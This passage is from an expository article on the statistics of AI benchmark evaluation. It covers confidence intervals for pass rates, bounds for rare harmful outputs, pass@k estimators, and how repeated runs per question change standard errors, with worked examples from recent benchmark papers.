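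More runs don't rescue the conditions either. Let n grow while the expected number of passes stays at 5, so that p shrinks as 5/n. The binomial distribution then approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 5, which is still skewed and still moves in whole-number steps, however large n becomes. Brown and colleagues used this to limit what the conditions can promise. For very large n, the lowest coverage among all values of p that meet the condition is at most

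- 0.875 if np and n(1 − p) must be at least 5,
- 0.913 if they must be at least 7,
- 0.926 if they must be at least 10.

These figures are upper bounds on the worst-case coverage. A closer calculation in the same article puts the Wald interval's worst-case coverage at 0.870 for a threshold of 5 and 0.905 for a threshold of 10, compared with 0.936 and 0.938 for the Wilson interval. A rule of thumb for whether the normal curve fits the count is therefore a poor guide to the Wald interval, because it does not account for the substituted standard error.

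### Small AI evaluations

Miller recommends the Wald formula for AI benchmarks with "a large number of questions", but doesn't say how large. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for fewer than a few hundred questions. They note that specialised benchmarks often have only tens of questions per task, because expert-written questions are expensive. For instance, MLE Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and some categories of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath have fewer than three problems.

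Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated data, for which they knew the true success probability, p. They drew 100 values of p uniformly between 0 and 1. For each value, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. Every question in a set had the same p and an independent result. They calculated intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true p. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds, and the coverage figures barely changed.

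At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and at smaller sizes it did worse. This agrees well with averages that Agresti and Coull had calculated in 1998 from the binomial formula, also with p spread uniformly:

| Runs | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.641 | 0.955 | 0.990 |
| 15 | 0.819 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| 30 | 0.875 | 0.952 | 0.973 |
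| 50 | 0.901 | 0.952 | 0.969 |
| 100 | 0.922 | 0.951 | 0.965 |

The bootstrap's coverage was also far too low in small samples, even though Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval. This method draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their pass rates as the interval. More resamples wouldn't have helped, because resampling pass/fail data produces binomial counts with success probability p̂. The resampled pass rates therefore have a standard deviation of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), the same estimate that causes problems in the Wald interval.

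Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, also found the Wald interval and the ordinary bootstrap to be the least accurate methods in simulations with 10 to 250 observations. Anglin proposes adding one or two artificial passes and the same number of artificial failures before resampling, an idea also used in the Agresti–Coull interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Based on the results, Arawjo warned researchers against bootstrap intervals and wrote a software package that picks a method from the sample size and data type.

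In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior both came close to the intended coverage at every sample size. The Bayesian intervals were bound to do so, because they assume that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the simulation drew p that way. When the prior matches the process that generates p, a 95% Bayesian interval contains p exactly 95% of the time on average. The Bayesian result therefore confirms that the software works, but it isn't evidence that the method suits real models, because their success probabilities aren't drawn from a uniform distribution.

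Bowyer and colleagues also tested the uniform prior on true values drawn from distributions concentrated near 0.5, 0.83 or 0.17, and ran simulations with p fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. When the prior was mismatched, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. Their coverage generally stayed at least as good as the Wald interval's, which is better support for the method than the main simulation provides.

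The Wald interval's average coverage of 92.5% at 100 questions also depends on drawing the true pass rate p uniformly. Coverage is 94.3% at p = 0.5 but about 87% at p = 0.98, so an evaluator whose models pass nearly every question should expect coverage closer to 87%.

The practical disagreement with Miller is smaller than it sounds. All these authors want error bars on evaluation results, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For 3,275 correct answers out of 5,000, the limits of the Wald and Wilson intervals differ by about 0.0001. For 137 out of 164 (the size of HumanEval, a coding benchmark Miller uses as an example), the Wald interval is 0.779 to 0.892 and the Wilson interval is 0.771 to 0.884. Few decisions would depend on that difference. For 45 out of 50, however, the lower limits differ by three percentage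 points.

Bowyer and colleagues say that there is no fixed n above which the normal approximation becomes reliable, and that they worded their title vaguely to avoid suggesting one. In their view, whether n is large enough depends on the context and is hard to know beforehand. The exact calculations support this view, since 17 runs can give better coverage than 40, and at p = 0.005 even 592 runs are too few. Their other argument, that the better methods take no extra effort, seems to me the decisive one for pass/fail data.

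A Wilson interval takes one line of code and performs no worse than a Wald interval at large n, so an evaluator who uses it never has to decide whether n is large enough for a Wald interval.

Some recent benchmark papers already use Wilson intervals. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives them for all its rates because the groups of tasks are small and many of the rates are close to zero, and *PCBSchemaGen* (2026), on circuit-board design by AI models, gives them for pass rates. Wilson intervals are still wide when there are few runs. If a model passes about half of its runs, the interval extends roughly 23 percentage points either side of its midpoint at 15 runs, and 17 points at 30.

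### Minimum coverage or average coverage

Statisticians agree about the Wald interval but disagree about Clopper–Pearson, mainly because "95% coverage" can mean either at least 95% for every p or about 95% on average over the values of p that a user is likely to meet. Clopper–Pearson meets the first standard. Because coverage jumps as p changes, any method that meets it must have coverage above 95% for most values of p, so Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than the second standard requires. Wilson meets the second standard almost exactly but fails the first, because its coverage falls below 95% for some values of p.

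Agresti and Coull prefer the second standard because, they argue, most practitioners understand a confidence level as a long-run success rate over many different problems, not as a worst case. They calculate that, with 50 runs, the Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% than the Clopper–Pearson interval's over 96% of the range of p. However, the Wilson interval's coverage can fall to about 84% in two narrow regions where p is close to 0 or 1.

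Several statisticians defended the guarantee in replies printed with the 2001 article by Brown and colleagues. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that exceeding the advertised accuracy is better than falling short of it. They also objected that critics of exact methods had used a weak example, Clopper–Pearson. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval also guarantees 95%, but uses a computer search to make the interval shorter. They found that with 25 runs it was at most 0.025 longer than the Jeffreys interval.

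Brown and colleagues answered that this difference is 8% or 10% of the interval's length, which they didn't consider negligible. They also argued that statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee derived from one is approximate too. This second point matters especially for AI evaluations. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes independent runs with a single p, and an evaluator who violates that assumption gets a wider interval without the guarantee.

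The choice of interval should depend on its purpose. A developer who has to show that a model's failure probability is below some limit has good reason to accept a wider interval in exchange for guaranteed coverage, since the coverage of an approximate interval can fall below 95% at some values of p. Someone reporting hundreds of pass rates on a leaderboard will want about 95% of the intervals to contain the true rate, and Wilson or Jeffreys intervals come closer to that.

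The same distinction explains why the continuity correction makes the Wilson interval more conservative, even though it makes the normal curve much more accurate for a binomial probability. The correction raises the interval's average coverage at 50 runs from 0.952 to 0.969, the same as Clopper–Pearson. The corrected curve closely approximates the probability of the observed count or anything more extreme, and Clopper–Pearson uses that same probability, so the corrected interval is similarly conservative. Casella recommended the correction for that reason, while Agresti and Coull advise against it. The mid-P value counts only half the probability of the observed result, which removes most of the excess coverage, and Brown and colleagues show that the resulting interval is very nearly the Jeffreys interval.

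Statisticians' opinions of the Agresti–Coull interval also depend on how much they care about its length. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (Kahouadji, 2025) compares coverage for every number of runs up to 1,000 and finds that adding four artificial observations at the 95% level does better than the Wilson interval. *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) also considers length, and finds the Agresti–Coull interval to be the longest of the five it studies. In 2001, Brown, Cai and DasGupta had recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 runs and Agresti–Coull beyond that, mostly because it is easy to remember. Agresti and Coull prefer the Wilson interval for practical work and keep their own for teaching.

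The Wilson interval's total error is close to 5%, but the two ends don't contribute equally, which matters to evaluators who need only one of them. With 100 runs at p = 0.95, the upper limit falls below the true value in 2.8% of experiments, while the lower limit lies above it in only 0.6%. The lower limit is therefore a cautious basis for saying that a model passes *at least* that often, and the upper limit is a less cautious basis for saying that it passes *at most* that often. The Jeffreys interval divides its errors more evenly once the jumps average out, so it is the better of the two for a one-sided claim.

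## Very low and very high pass rates

Developers often want to show that a model almost never produces a harmful answer or almost always completes a task. Even thousands of runs may then yield few or no harmful answers or failures. The normal curve fits such small counts badly because its accuracy depends on the expected numbers of passes and failures, np and n(1 − p). A large n doesn't help if either number stays small.

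### The Poisson limit

Take failures as the rare outcome, and let p be the failure probability. Suppose the number of runs grows while the expected number of failures stays fixed at λ, so that p = λ/n. The binomial probability of exactly k failures is then

P(X = k) = (λ^k / k!) · [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / n^k] · (1 − λ/n)^n · (1 − λ/n)^(−k).

As n grows, the square bracket and the last factor both approach 1, and (1 − λ/n)^n approaches e^(−λ). This leaves

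P(X = k) → e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!,

which is the Poisson distribution with mean λ. Its variance is also λ and its skewness is 1/√λ, so it looks like a bell curve only when λ is large. None of this contradicts the de Moivre–Laplace theorem, which keeps p fixed as n grows and so makes the expected numbers of passes and failures grow too.

With 1,000 runs and a failure rate of 0.2%, λ is 2:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Exact binomial | Poisson | Normal, with continuity correction |
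|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| 6 or more | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

The Poisson probabilities are all within 0.0003 of the exact ones. The normal curve puts nearly 4% of its area on negative numbers of failures, and it gives less than half the true probability of six or more failures.

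More runs at the same λ improve the Poisson approximation but not the normal one. Mattner's lower bound on the normal curve's worst error implies that an uncorrected curve is wrong by about 0.10 somewhere whenever the variance is near 2, whatever n is. For the Poisson distribution, Lucien Le Cam proved in 1960 that the error in any probability is at most np². This holds because a Poisson count with mean np is the sum of n independent Poisson counts with mean p, and each of these can be paired with a run. The two members of a pair can be drawn together so that they differ with probability at most p². The totals can differ only if some pair does, which has probability at most np². That bound is 0.004 for 1,000 runs at 0.2%, and 0.000004 for a million runs at two failures per million.

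### No failures at all

In the example above, the evaluator sees no failures in 13.5% of experiments. The estimated standard error is then √(0 × 1 / 1000) = 0, and the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that an estimated standard error of zero doesn't establish that the true probability is exactly 0 or 1. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling from 1,000 passes always gives 1,000 passes. The 95% Wald interval contains the true rate in only 86% of experiments here, mostly because of the experiments with no failures.

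An exact bound needs no standard error. The probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. It equals 0.05 when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure probability is above this value, the probability of a clean result is below 5%. An evaluator who reports the value as an upper bound after every clean result will therefore be wrong in fewer than 5% of experiments, whatever p is. The value is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit.

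The bound is always slightly below 3/n. Since 0.05^(1/n) = e^(−2.996/n), and e^(−x) is greater than 1 − x for any positive x, the bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is less than 2.996/n. Statisticians call the approximation 3/n the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formal treatment of zero-count bounds to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Claim about the failure probability | Failure-free runs needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
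|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more runs, while reducing the upper limit on the failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as many.

A Bayesian analysis gives almost the same number. With a uniform prior, n runs without a failure give a Beta(1, n + 1) posterior for the failure probability, whose 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)).

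To claim a failure probability below 1% at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 299 runs if none fail, or 473 if one fails. The evaluator has to choose between these two plans beforehand. Suppose the evaluator instead starts with 299 runs and extends the experiment to 473 if exactly one fails. If the true failure probability is exactly 1%, the chance of no failures in the first 299 runs is 0.050, and the chance of one failure among them followed by 174 runs without a failure is 0.026. The evaluator would therefore wrongly claim "below 1%" about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

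For small numbers of failures, Mattner offers a formula that fits on the back of an envelope. With p̂ as the observed failure rate and z = 1.645 for 95% confidence, the exact one-sided upper bound is always below

p̂ + z · √( [p̂(1 − p̂) + (1 + z²/9)/n] / n ) + (1 + z²/3)/n.

This is the one-sided Wald bound with two correction terms. For 2 failures in 1,000 runs, it gives 0.69%, compared with 0.63% for the exact bound and 0.43% for the Wald bound. With no failures, it gives 3.78/n, which is conservative but usable, whereas the Wald bound is zero.

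### Tests for rare harmful outputs

The conclusion an evaluator can draw from seeing no harmful answers depends on how the prompts were chosen. If 299 runs of one prompt produce no harmful answer, the chance of harm on that prompt is below 1%, at 95% confidence. If 299 different prompts, run once each, produce no harmful answer, the same bound applies to the average chance of harm over those prompts. If the prompts were drawn at random from a population, it also applies to the average over that population. The probability of seeing no harmful answers from a given set of prompts is the product of 1 − p over the prompts, where p is each prompt's chance of harm. For a given average p, this product is largest when every prompt has the same p, so differences between the prompts can only make the bound more cautious.

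Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply Clopper–Pearson intervals to one fixed prompt. At a temperature of 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, and at 1.0 they saw four. In the first case the interval's lower limit is zero, and it would stay there however many clean runs they added, although a language model's chance of harm is rarely exactly zero. For a positive lower limit, they search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. (They also use two-sided intervals, whose upper limit after a clean result is 1 − 0.025^(1/n) at the 95% level. A claim of "below 1%" then takes 368 runs.)

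Many safety tests run each prompt only once, so they can miss many of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five older open-weight models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For the other four models, this share ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%.

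The change in temperature may account for part of the increase, but the share kept rising with more samples. Errors by the grader, another language model, are a larger worry. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that drew only harmless answers would have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 samples. At such low rates, an evaluator needs to read the flagged answers before counting them.

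If a model gives no harmful answers in 10,000 samples of one request, the rule of three puts its rate of harmful answers to that request below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers to about 81 of the 313 requests. For all 81 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs an error rate of 0.05/81, which raises the bound to 0.074%. A model that received a million such requests a day could meet this bound and still give 740 harmful answers a day.

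Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two possible rates of harm, one half the other. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it is hardly evidence for the lower rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts is less than twice as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one.

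This limit applies to prompts that rarely provoke harm. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. The success rates of a real attack are hard to establish, because the evaluator needs to know how often it works on both kinds of model. An attack that succeeds equally often on both provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

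### 49 out of 50

The same problem arises at very high pass rates, where the best models now have few failures to count. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a program can check. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 49 with web search and 46 without it. The model attempted each problem once in each setting, and the paper warns that another run could give a different score.

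For a score of 49 out of 50, the Wald interval is 0.941 to 1.019, which includes impossible pass rates above 1. The Wilson interval is 0.895 to 0.996, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10.5%, a factor of nearly 30. The score therefore shows that the failure rate is low, but not whether it is closer to one wrong answer in ten or one in 250.

The Wilson interval is for GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on new questions of the same kind, assuming the 50 problems are like random draws from some population. That population is loosely defined, since the organisers asked experts they knew for the hardest problems they could devise. The interval doesn't describe what would happen if the model attempted the same 50 problems again. No model solved the one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed. If GPT-6 Astra would always fail that problem and always solve the others, it would score 49 every time.

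Marking errors can matter as much as sampling error at this level. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. They then checked with the experts who had contributed the problems and found subtle errors in the reference solutions. After the corrections, all of those answers were right, and each one added two percentage points to the score. They also found two prompts that didn't fully specify their conventions, and adjusted the marking to accept the conventions the models had chosen. A confidence interval for sampling error doesn't cover such changes, because it describes only how the score would vary under the same marking.

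### At least one pass, or every pass

Evaluators often report two quantities that depend heavily on very low and very high success probabilities. For one task with success probability p and k independent runs,

- pass@k is the probability that at least one run passes, 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- pass^k is the probability that all k runs pass, p^k.

The chance of passing at least once suits work where someone can check the answers and keep a good one, and the chance of passing every run suits work where any failure causes harm. The two measures can rank models very differently. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 runs per task. Kimi-K3 passed at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, the highest share of any model, compared with 79.1% for Claude Opus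 5. But Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 241 tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so on only 68.

Both pass@k and pass^k magnify errors in p. The slope of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is close to k when p is near 0. The slope of pass^k is kp^(k−1), which is close to k when p is near 1. If an evaluator estimates p as 0.02 when it is 0.01, the estimate of pass@10 is 0.183 instead of 0.096. Estimating p as 0.98 when it is 0.99 lowers the estimate of pass^10 from 0.904 to 0.817.

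The standard estimate of pass@k comes from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues. After C passes in N runs, it is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one pass:

h(C) = 1 − C(N − C, k) / C(N, k),

where the brackets with two numbers denote binomial coefficients, as before. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated experiments is exactly pass@k, because every group of k runs contains a pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its distribution, however, can be far from normal. For 20 runs of a task with p = 0.05, the true pass@10 is 0.401, and the possible estimates are:

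| Passes in 20 runs | Probability | Estimate of pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.358 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.89 |
| 4 or more | 0.016 | 0.96 or more |

One extra pass can raise the estimate from 0 to 0.5, and no possible result gives an estimate between those two values.

### Why the delta method fails here

The usual way to get a standard error for a function of a pass rate is the delta method. It replaces the function g by its tangent line at p, so that g(p̂) ≈ g(p) + g′(p)(p̂ − p). The standard error of g(p̂) is then approximately the slope times the standard error of p̂. For pass@k this gives

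k(1 − p)^(k−1) · √(p(1 − p) / N).

If p̂ is approximately normal and the curve is nearly straight over the range in which p̂ usually falls, g(p̂) is approximately normal too. With 20 runs and k = 10, the curve bends too much. Li and colleagues give an exact standard error instead. It is the square root of the average squared estimate minus the square of its mean:

SE = √( Σ h(c)² · C(N, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(N−c) − [1 − (1 − p)^k]² ),

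where the sum runs over every possible number of passes c from 0 to N. For 20 runs, the two methods compare as follows:

| Success probability | True pass@10 | Exact standard error | Delta method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.325 | 0.307 |
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.293 | 0.260 |
| 0.3 | 0.972 | 0.066 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.0064 | 0.0022 |

The delta method becomes less accurate as p rises, because the curve flattens. At p = 0.5 the curve's tangent is almost horizontal, but an unlucky set of runs can put p̂ on the steep part of the curve.

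Milletarì and Kundu derive the same variance by considering two groups of k runs chosen at random from the N. If the groups share r runs, the probability that both contain only failures is (1 − p)^(2k−r). Averaging this over all possible overlaps and subtracting (1 − p)^(2k) gives the variance. Replacing 1 − p with p gives the variance of the corresponding unbiased estimate of pass^k.

The exact formula gives the correct standard error only at the true p. In practice the evaluator has to substitute p̂, and after 0 or 20 passes the formula then gives a standard error of zero, as the delta method does. For the task with p = 0.05, I calculate that the interval of 1.96 such standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true pass@10 only after one or two passes, so its coverage is 57%.

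A better method is to calculate a confidence interval for p and convert its two ends to pass@k. Because pass@k always rises with p, the converted interval contains pass@k exactly when the original contains p, so both have the same coverage. In this example, the coverage is 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper–Pearson. The converted intervals are wide. After one pass in 20 runs, the Wilson interval for pass@10 runs from 0.09 to 0.93.

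The same conversion works for the zero-failure bound. After no passes in N runs, the 95% upper bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/N). After N passes in N runs, the 95% lower bound on pass^k is 0.05^(k/N). When k equals N, these bounds are 0.95 and 0.05, so a task that a model passes 20 times out of 20 could have a pass^20 as low as 5%.

Observed pass rates of 0% and 100% are common. On Thinkingbox-Bench, Claude Opus 5 failed all 20 runs on 106 tasks and passed all 20 on 241, so the estimated standard error is zero for 347 of the 507 tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, it is zero for 378 tasks. The score for the whole benchmark is much closer to normally distributed than the estimated pass rate for any single task because it averages over hundreds of tasks, but averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty about tasks with very low or very high pass rates.

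Averaging also doesn't remove bias. For pass^k, Li and colleagues use (C/N)^k, the observed pass rate raised to the power k. They prefer it to the unbiased estimate, C(C, k)/C(N, k), because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k passes and so can't distinguish between models on hard tasks. But Milletarì and Kundu show that (C/N)^k is too high on average. Raising to the kth power gives more weight to lucky results than to unlucky ones. For a task with p = 0.9 and 20 runs, the true pass^20 is 0.12, while the average of (C/20)^20 is 0.26. When k equals N, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks with a perfect record. For Kimi-K3, that share is 13.4%, while Li and colleagues report 17.6%.

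Some claims need a k far larger than the number of runs, such as whether a model could solve a problem given a thousand attempts. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, shows that pass@k always lies between 63% and 100% of the smaller of kp and 1, where p is the probability of success on one attempt. To estimate pass@1,000, an evaluator therefore has to distinguish a success probability of zero from one of about 0.001. Twenty failures can't do that, since they rule out only probabilities above 14%. Ye concludes that when k is much larger than the number of runs, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k. Claude Opus 5 might be unable to solve any of its 106 unsolved tasks, or it might solve nearly all of them within 1,000 attempts, so the 20 runs per task are compatible with a pass@1,000 from about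 79% to nearly 100%.

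## Questions with different success probabilities

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 20 times on each of 50 questions. The model has a success probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, so about 500 of the 1,000 runs pass. Pooling the runs into one binomial count with p = 0.5 gives the pass rate a standard error of √(0.25/1000), or about 0.016.

That would be right if the 1,000 runs were on 1,000 different questions drawn at random, but here 50 questions were run 20 times each. The correct standard error is 0.0095 for the model's average on these 50 questions (the fixed-benchmark target) and 0.057 for its average on the population they come from (the new-question target).

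### Where the variance comes from

Draw one question at random from the population and run the model on it once. Let X be the score (1 or 0), p the success probability on that question, and μ the average of p over the population. The distance of the score from its overall average has two parts:

X − μ = (X − p) + (p − μ).

Now square both sides and average. For any given question, p − μ is a constant and X − p averages zero, so their product averages zero too. Only the squares remain:

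Var(X) = w + v,

where w is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions and v is the variance of p between questions. This is the law of total variance. In the example, w is 0.09, because 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9 are equal, and v is 0.4², or 0.16. They add up to 0.25, the variance in the pooled formula.

For pass/fail results, w + v always equals μ(1 − μ), so two sets of questions with the same pass rate have the same total but can have very different values of w and v. NIST found such a pair in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The models it tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. But on the table problems, the models' results on any one problem were more consistent, and success rates varied more from problem to problem.

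Now take m questions with R runs on each. If the questions are fixed, only the runs can vary. The pass rate is the average of mR independent runs whose own variances average w, so

variance for the fixed-benchmark target = w / (mR),

with w averaged over the questions on the list. If the questions are random draws as well, the pass rate on a single question has variance v + w/R, because p differs between questions and the R runs add their own noise. Averaging over m independent questions divides this by m:

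variance for the new-question target = (v + w/R) / m.

More runs reduce w/R but do not change v. In the example, the choice of questions contributes 0.0032 to the variance, or 97% of the total, and the runs contribute only 0.00009.

With one run per question, the new-question formula becomes (v + w)/m, which equals μ(1 − μ)/m. The simple standard error of a one-run benchmark is therefore right for new questions but too large for the fixed list.

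In an intermediate case, an evaluator runs a random subset of m out of a benchmark's M questions to estimate the average over all M. Survey statisticians then multiply v/m by 1 − m/M, the finite-population correction. Running 200 questions out of 500 leaves 60% of the question variance, and running all 500 leaves none. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tried to predict the standard deviation of benchmark scores from earlier results, and its predictions were off by 13–35% without this correction.

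### The design effect

Milletarì and Kundu derive the same variance from the correlations between runs on the same question. These runs are independent once p is known, but an evaluator who doesn't know p learns about it from each run. In the example, a run on a randomly drawn question passes with probability 0.5. If it passes, the question is probably easy, and the next run on it passes with probability 0.82.

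The covariance of two runs on the same question is v. Dividing by the variance of one run gives the intraclass correlation:

ρ = v / (v + w).

This ratio is 0 when every question has the same p, and 1 when every p is 0 or 1. In the example, it is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

The total score on one question is a sum of R runs. Its variance contains R variances of v + w and R(R − 1) covariances of v, which add up to

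R(v + w) · [1 + (R − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* credits it to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, which dealt with groups of people rather than groups of runs. Here it is 1 + 19 × 0.64 = 13.16, so the correct standard error for new questions is √13.16 ≈ 3.6 times the pooled one. An evaluator who ran 76 different questions once each would learn as much about the population as from these 1,000 runs.

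For the fixed list the pooled variance is too large instead, and the correct one is 1 − ρ times as big.

| Target | Variance relative to pooled | Standard error in the example | How often the pooled 95% interval contains the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 1 − ρ = 0.36 | 0.0095 | 99.9% |
| New questions | 1 + (R − 1)ρ = 13.16 | 0.057 | 41% |

Adding runs per question makes the pooled interval worse for new questions, because the interval keeps narrowing even though the number of questions stays the same. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 questions with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 runs per question, the pass rate was 0.4825, the pooled standard error was 0.025 and the correct one was 0.073. When they increased the runs per question to 100, the pooled standard error kept falling, but the correct one was still limited by the small number of questions.

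### Why the normal curve still fits

When the questions on a fixed list have different success probabilities, the number of passes follows a Poisson binomial distribution rather than a binomial one. This is the distribution of a sum of independent pass/fail trials whose success probabilities p can differ, and its variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over all runs. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) notes that the normal approximation follows from versions of the central limit theorem that don't require the trials to have the same p.

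Mattner's limit for unequal probabilities, 0.344/σ, depends only on the count's standard deviation, σ. The success probabilities can differ by any amount, provided that σ is large.

In the example, σ is √90, or 9.5 passes. The normal curve with that σ gives a 3.1% chance of a count more than 20 away from 500, which agrees with the exact probability. The pooled binomial distribution, whose σ is 15.8, gives 19%. Both distributions look like bell curves, so plotting the pooled one would not reveal that its variance is wrong. A wrong variance, rather than a wrong shape, is the usual error when evaluators pool runs across questions.

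The exception is a benchmark on which nearly every p is close to 0 or 1. For example, 100 questions might be run once each, with p = 0.99 on half and 0.01 on the other half. The expected 50 passes and 50 failures meet every textbook condition for the normal curve, but σ is only about 1. The number of passes is 50 plus the passes on hard questions minus the failures on easy ones, and both of those counts are nearly Poisson with mean 0.5. The chance of exactly 50 passes is 0.47, while the normal curve with the correct σ and a continuity correction gives 0.38.

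*A sharp uniform bound for the distribution of sums of Bernoulli trials* (2008) proves that no single count can have a probability above 0.469/σ, and that mixtures of this kind come arbitrarily close to that limit. By comparison, a normal curve peaks at 0.399/σ. For the fixed list, more runs solve the problem by raising σ, which reaches 4.4 with 20 runs per question.

More runs per question don't make the normal approximation reliable for new questions, because the sample size that matters there is the number of questions. If a model always passes 49 questions and always fails the fiftieth, a thousand runs of each give no more information about new questions than a single score of 49 out of 50. The earlier warnings about rare failures then apply with questions in place of runs.

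### Sixteen models on 99 problems

The size of ρ on a real benchmark has to be measured. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) took the 100 most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode in March 2026. They ran 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five times on each problem with each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal. LeetCode's own judge marked the programs. They dropped one problem because five requests for it returned nothing, which left 99 problems and 15,840 runs.

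For each model, they compared a Wilson interval computed from the 495 pooled runs with an interval for each target. The widths for the detailed prompt are below, in percentage points.

| Model | Pass rate | ρ | Pooled | New problems | These 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

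For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. These medians exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control. At the median ρ of 0.744, the formulas give nearly the same factors, √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99 for new problems and 1/√(1 − 0.744) = 1.98 for the fixed set.

The two factors nearly match, at about 2, only because each problem was run five times. With 20 runs per problem and the same ρ, the pooled interval would be too narrow by a factor of almost four for new problems, and still too wide by a factor of two for the fixed set.

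Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 data sets for each of three models, using success probabilities with the same mean and variance as that model's results. The pooled 95% interval contained the average for new problems in only 60–72% of the data sets, and the average for the fixed set in at least 99.6%.

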